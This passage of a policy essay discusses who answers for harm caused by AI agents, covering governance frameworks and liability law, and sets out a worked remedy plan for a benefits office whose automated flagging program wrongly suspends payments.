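Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, decide when a human must approve its actions, and check that the approval works. This is close to anticipatory oversight. The framework deals with tracing more directly than with answerability because it gives an affected person no right to a reply.

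*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the companies that build the underlying models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also finds the law inadequate and proposes changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. AIhub reports that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Relying on lawsuits can't work well until injured people know whom to sue.

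The gap is difficult to close fairly because the developer knows how its model tends to fail and each customer knows how it will use the model, but neither knows both. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the system primarily responsible, and give developers and integrators duties that match what they knew and could have prevented.

### A remedy plan for the benefits office

The auditor's sample of 100 flags shows where to begin. Suppose it contained 24 claims with late wage reports, of which 12 were wrong, and 10 missed appointments, of which 4 were wrong. The other 66 flags included only 4 errors. Scaled up to the month's 500 flags, this gives:

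| Reason for the flag | Flags | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late wage report | 120 | 60 |
| Missed appointment | 50 | 20 |
| Everything else | 330 | 20 |

The manager can act on the top two rows the same day by holding those 170 flags instead of sending them for suspension. About 80 people a month then keep money they are entitled to, while about 90 others are overpaid until a caseworker reaches their files, and the office may have to recover that money. The manager should tell the minister at the start how many people will be overpaid, because the overpayments come out of the minister's budget.

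| When | What changes | Who decides | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | The office holds the 170 flags | Manager | Run the 50 hospital pairs again and confirm that no patient loses money |
| This week | The appeals officer gets the power to pause one type of suspension | Manager | Ask her to use it without anyone's permission |
| This month | The office repays hospital patients it has already suspended | Manager | Search old files as well as complaints |
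| This month | Caseworkers ask claimants why they missed appointments, and ask employers for monthly pay | Manager | Test the fruit picker's case under both reporting schedules |
| Within three months | One more full-time caseworker starts | Minister | Plant errors like those the audit found |
| Within three months | A regulation sets the notice period and the period for averaging income | Minister, after hearing claimants | Read the published reasons |

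The notice period needs a new regulation, but the questions about missed appointments do not, because the rules already allow suspension only if there was no good reason for missing the appointment.

The manager becomes the owner of the chain, and her name goes on every suspension letter with a telephone number that reaches someone who can restore a payment. She answers first, even when the fault lies with the vendor. The contract should require the vendor to explain within five working days how the program treated any claim she asks about. If the vendor refuses, she shouldn't renew the contract. The minister answers for the regulation, and for the caseworkers' hours if the new post isn't provided.

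She also writes a short agenda for the program that includes triggers for stopping it, such as a second suspension of the same person within a year or a sudden rise in flags when incomes and rules haven't changed. Every month she compares the results with the agenda and records what she altered.

After three months, someone must decide whether to keep the program. The minister should publish the standard before the results come in, for example that no more than 5 per cent of suspensions may be wrong. Someone other than the manager should then check 400 suspensions, which would take 133 hours at 20 minutes a file. That sample would measure an error rate near 5 per cent to within about 2 percentage points. If the rate is clearly above the standard, or the hospital pairs still fail, the manager switches the program off and the caseworkers go back to choosing which claims to check.
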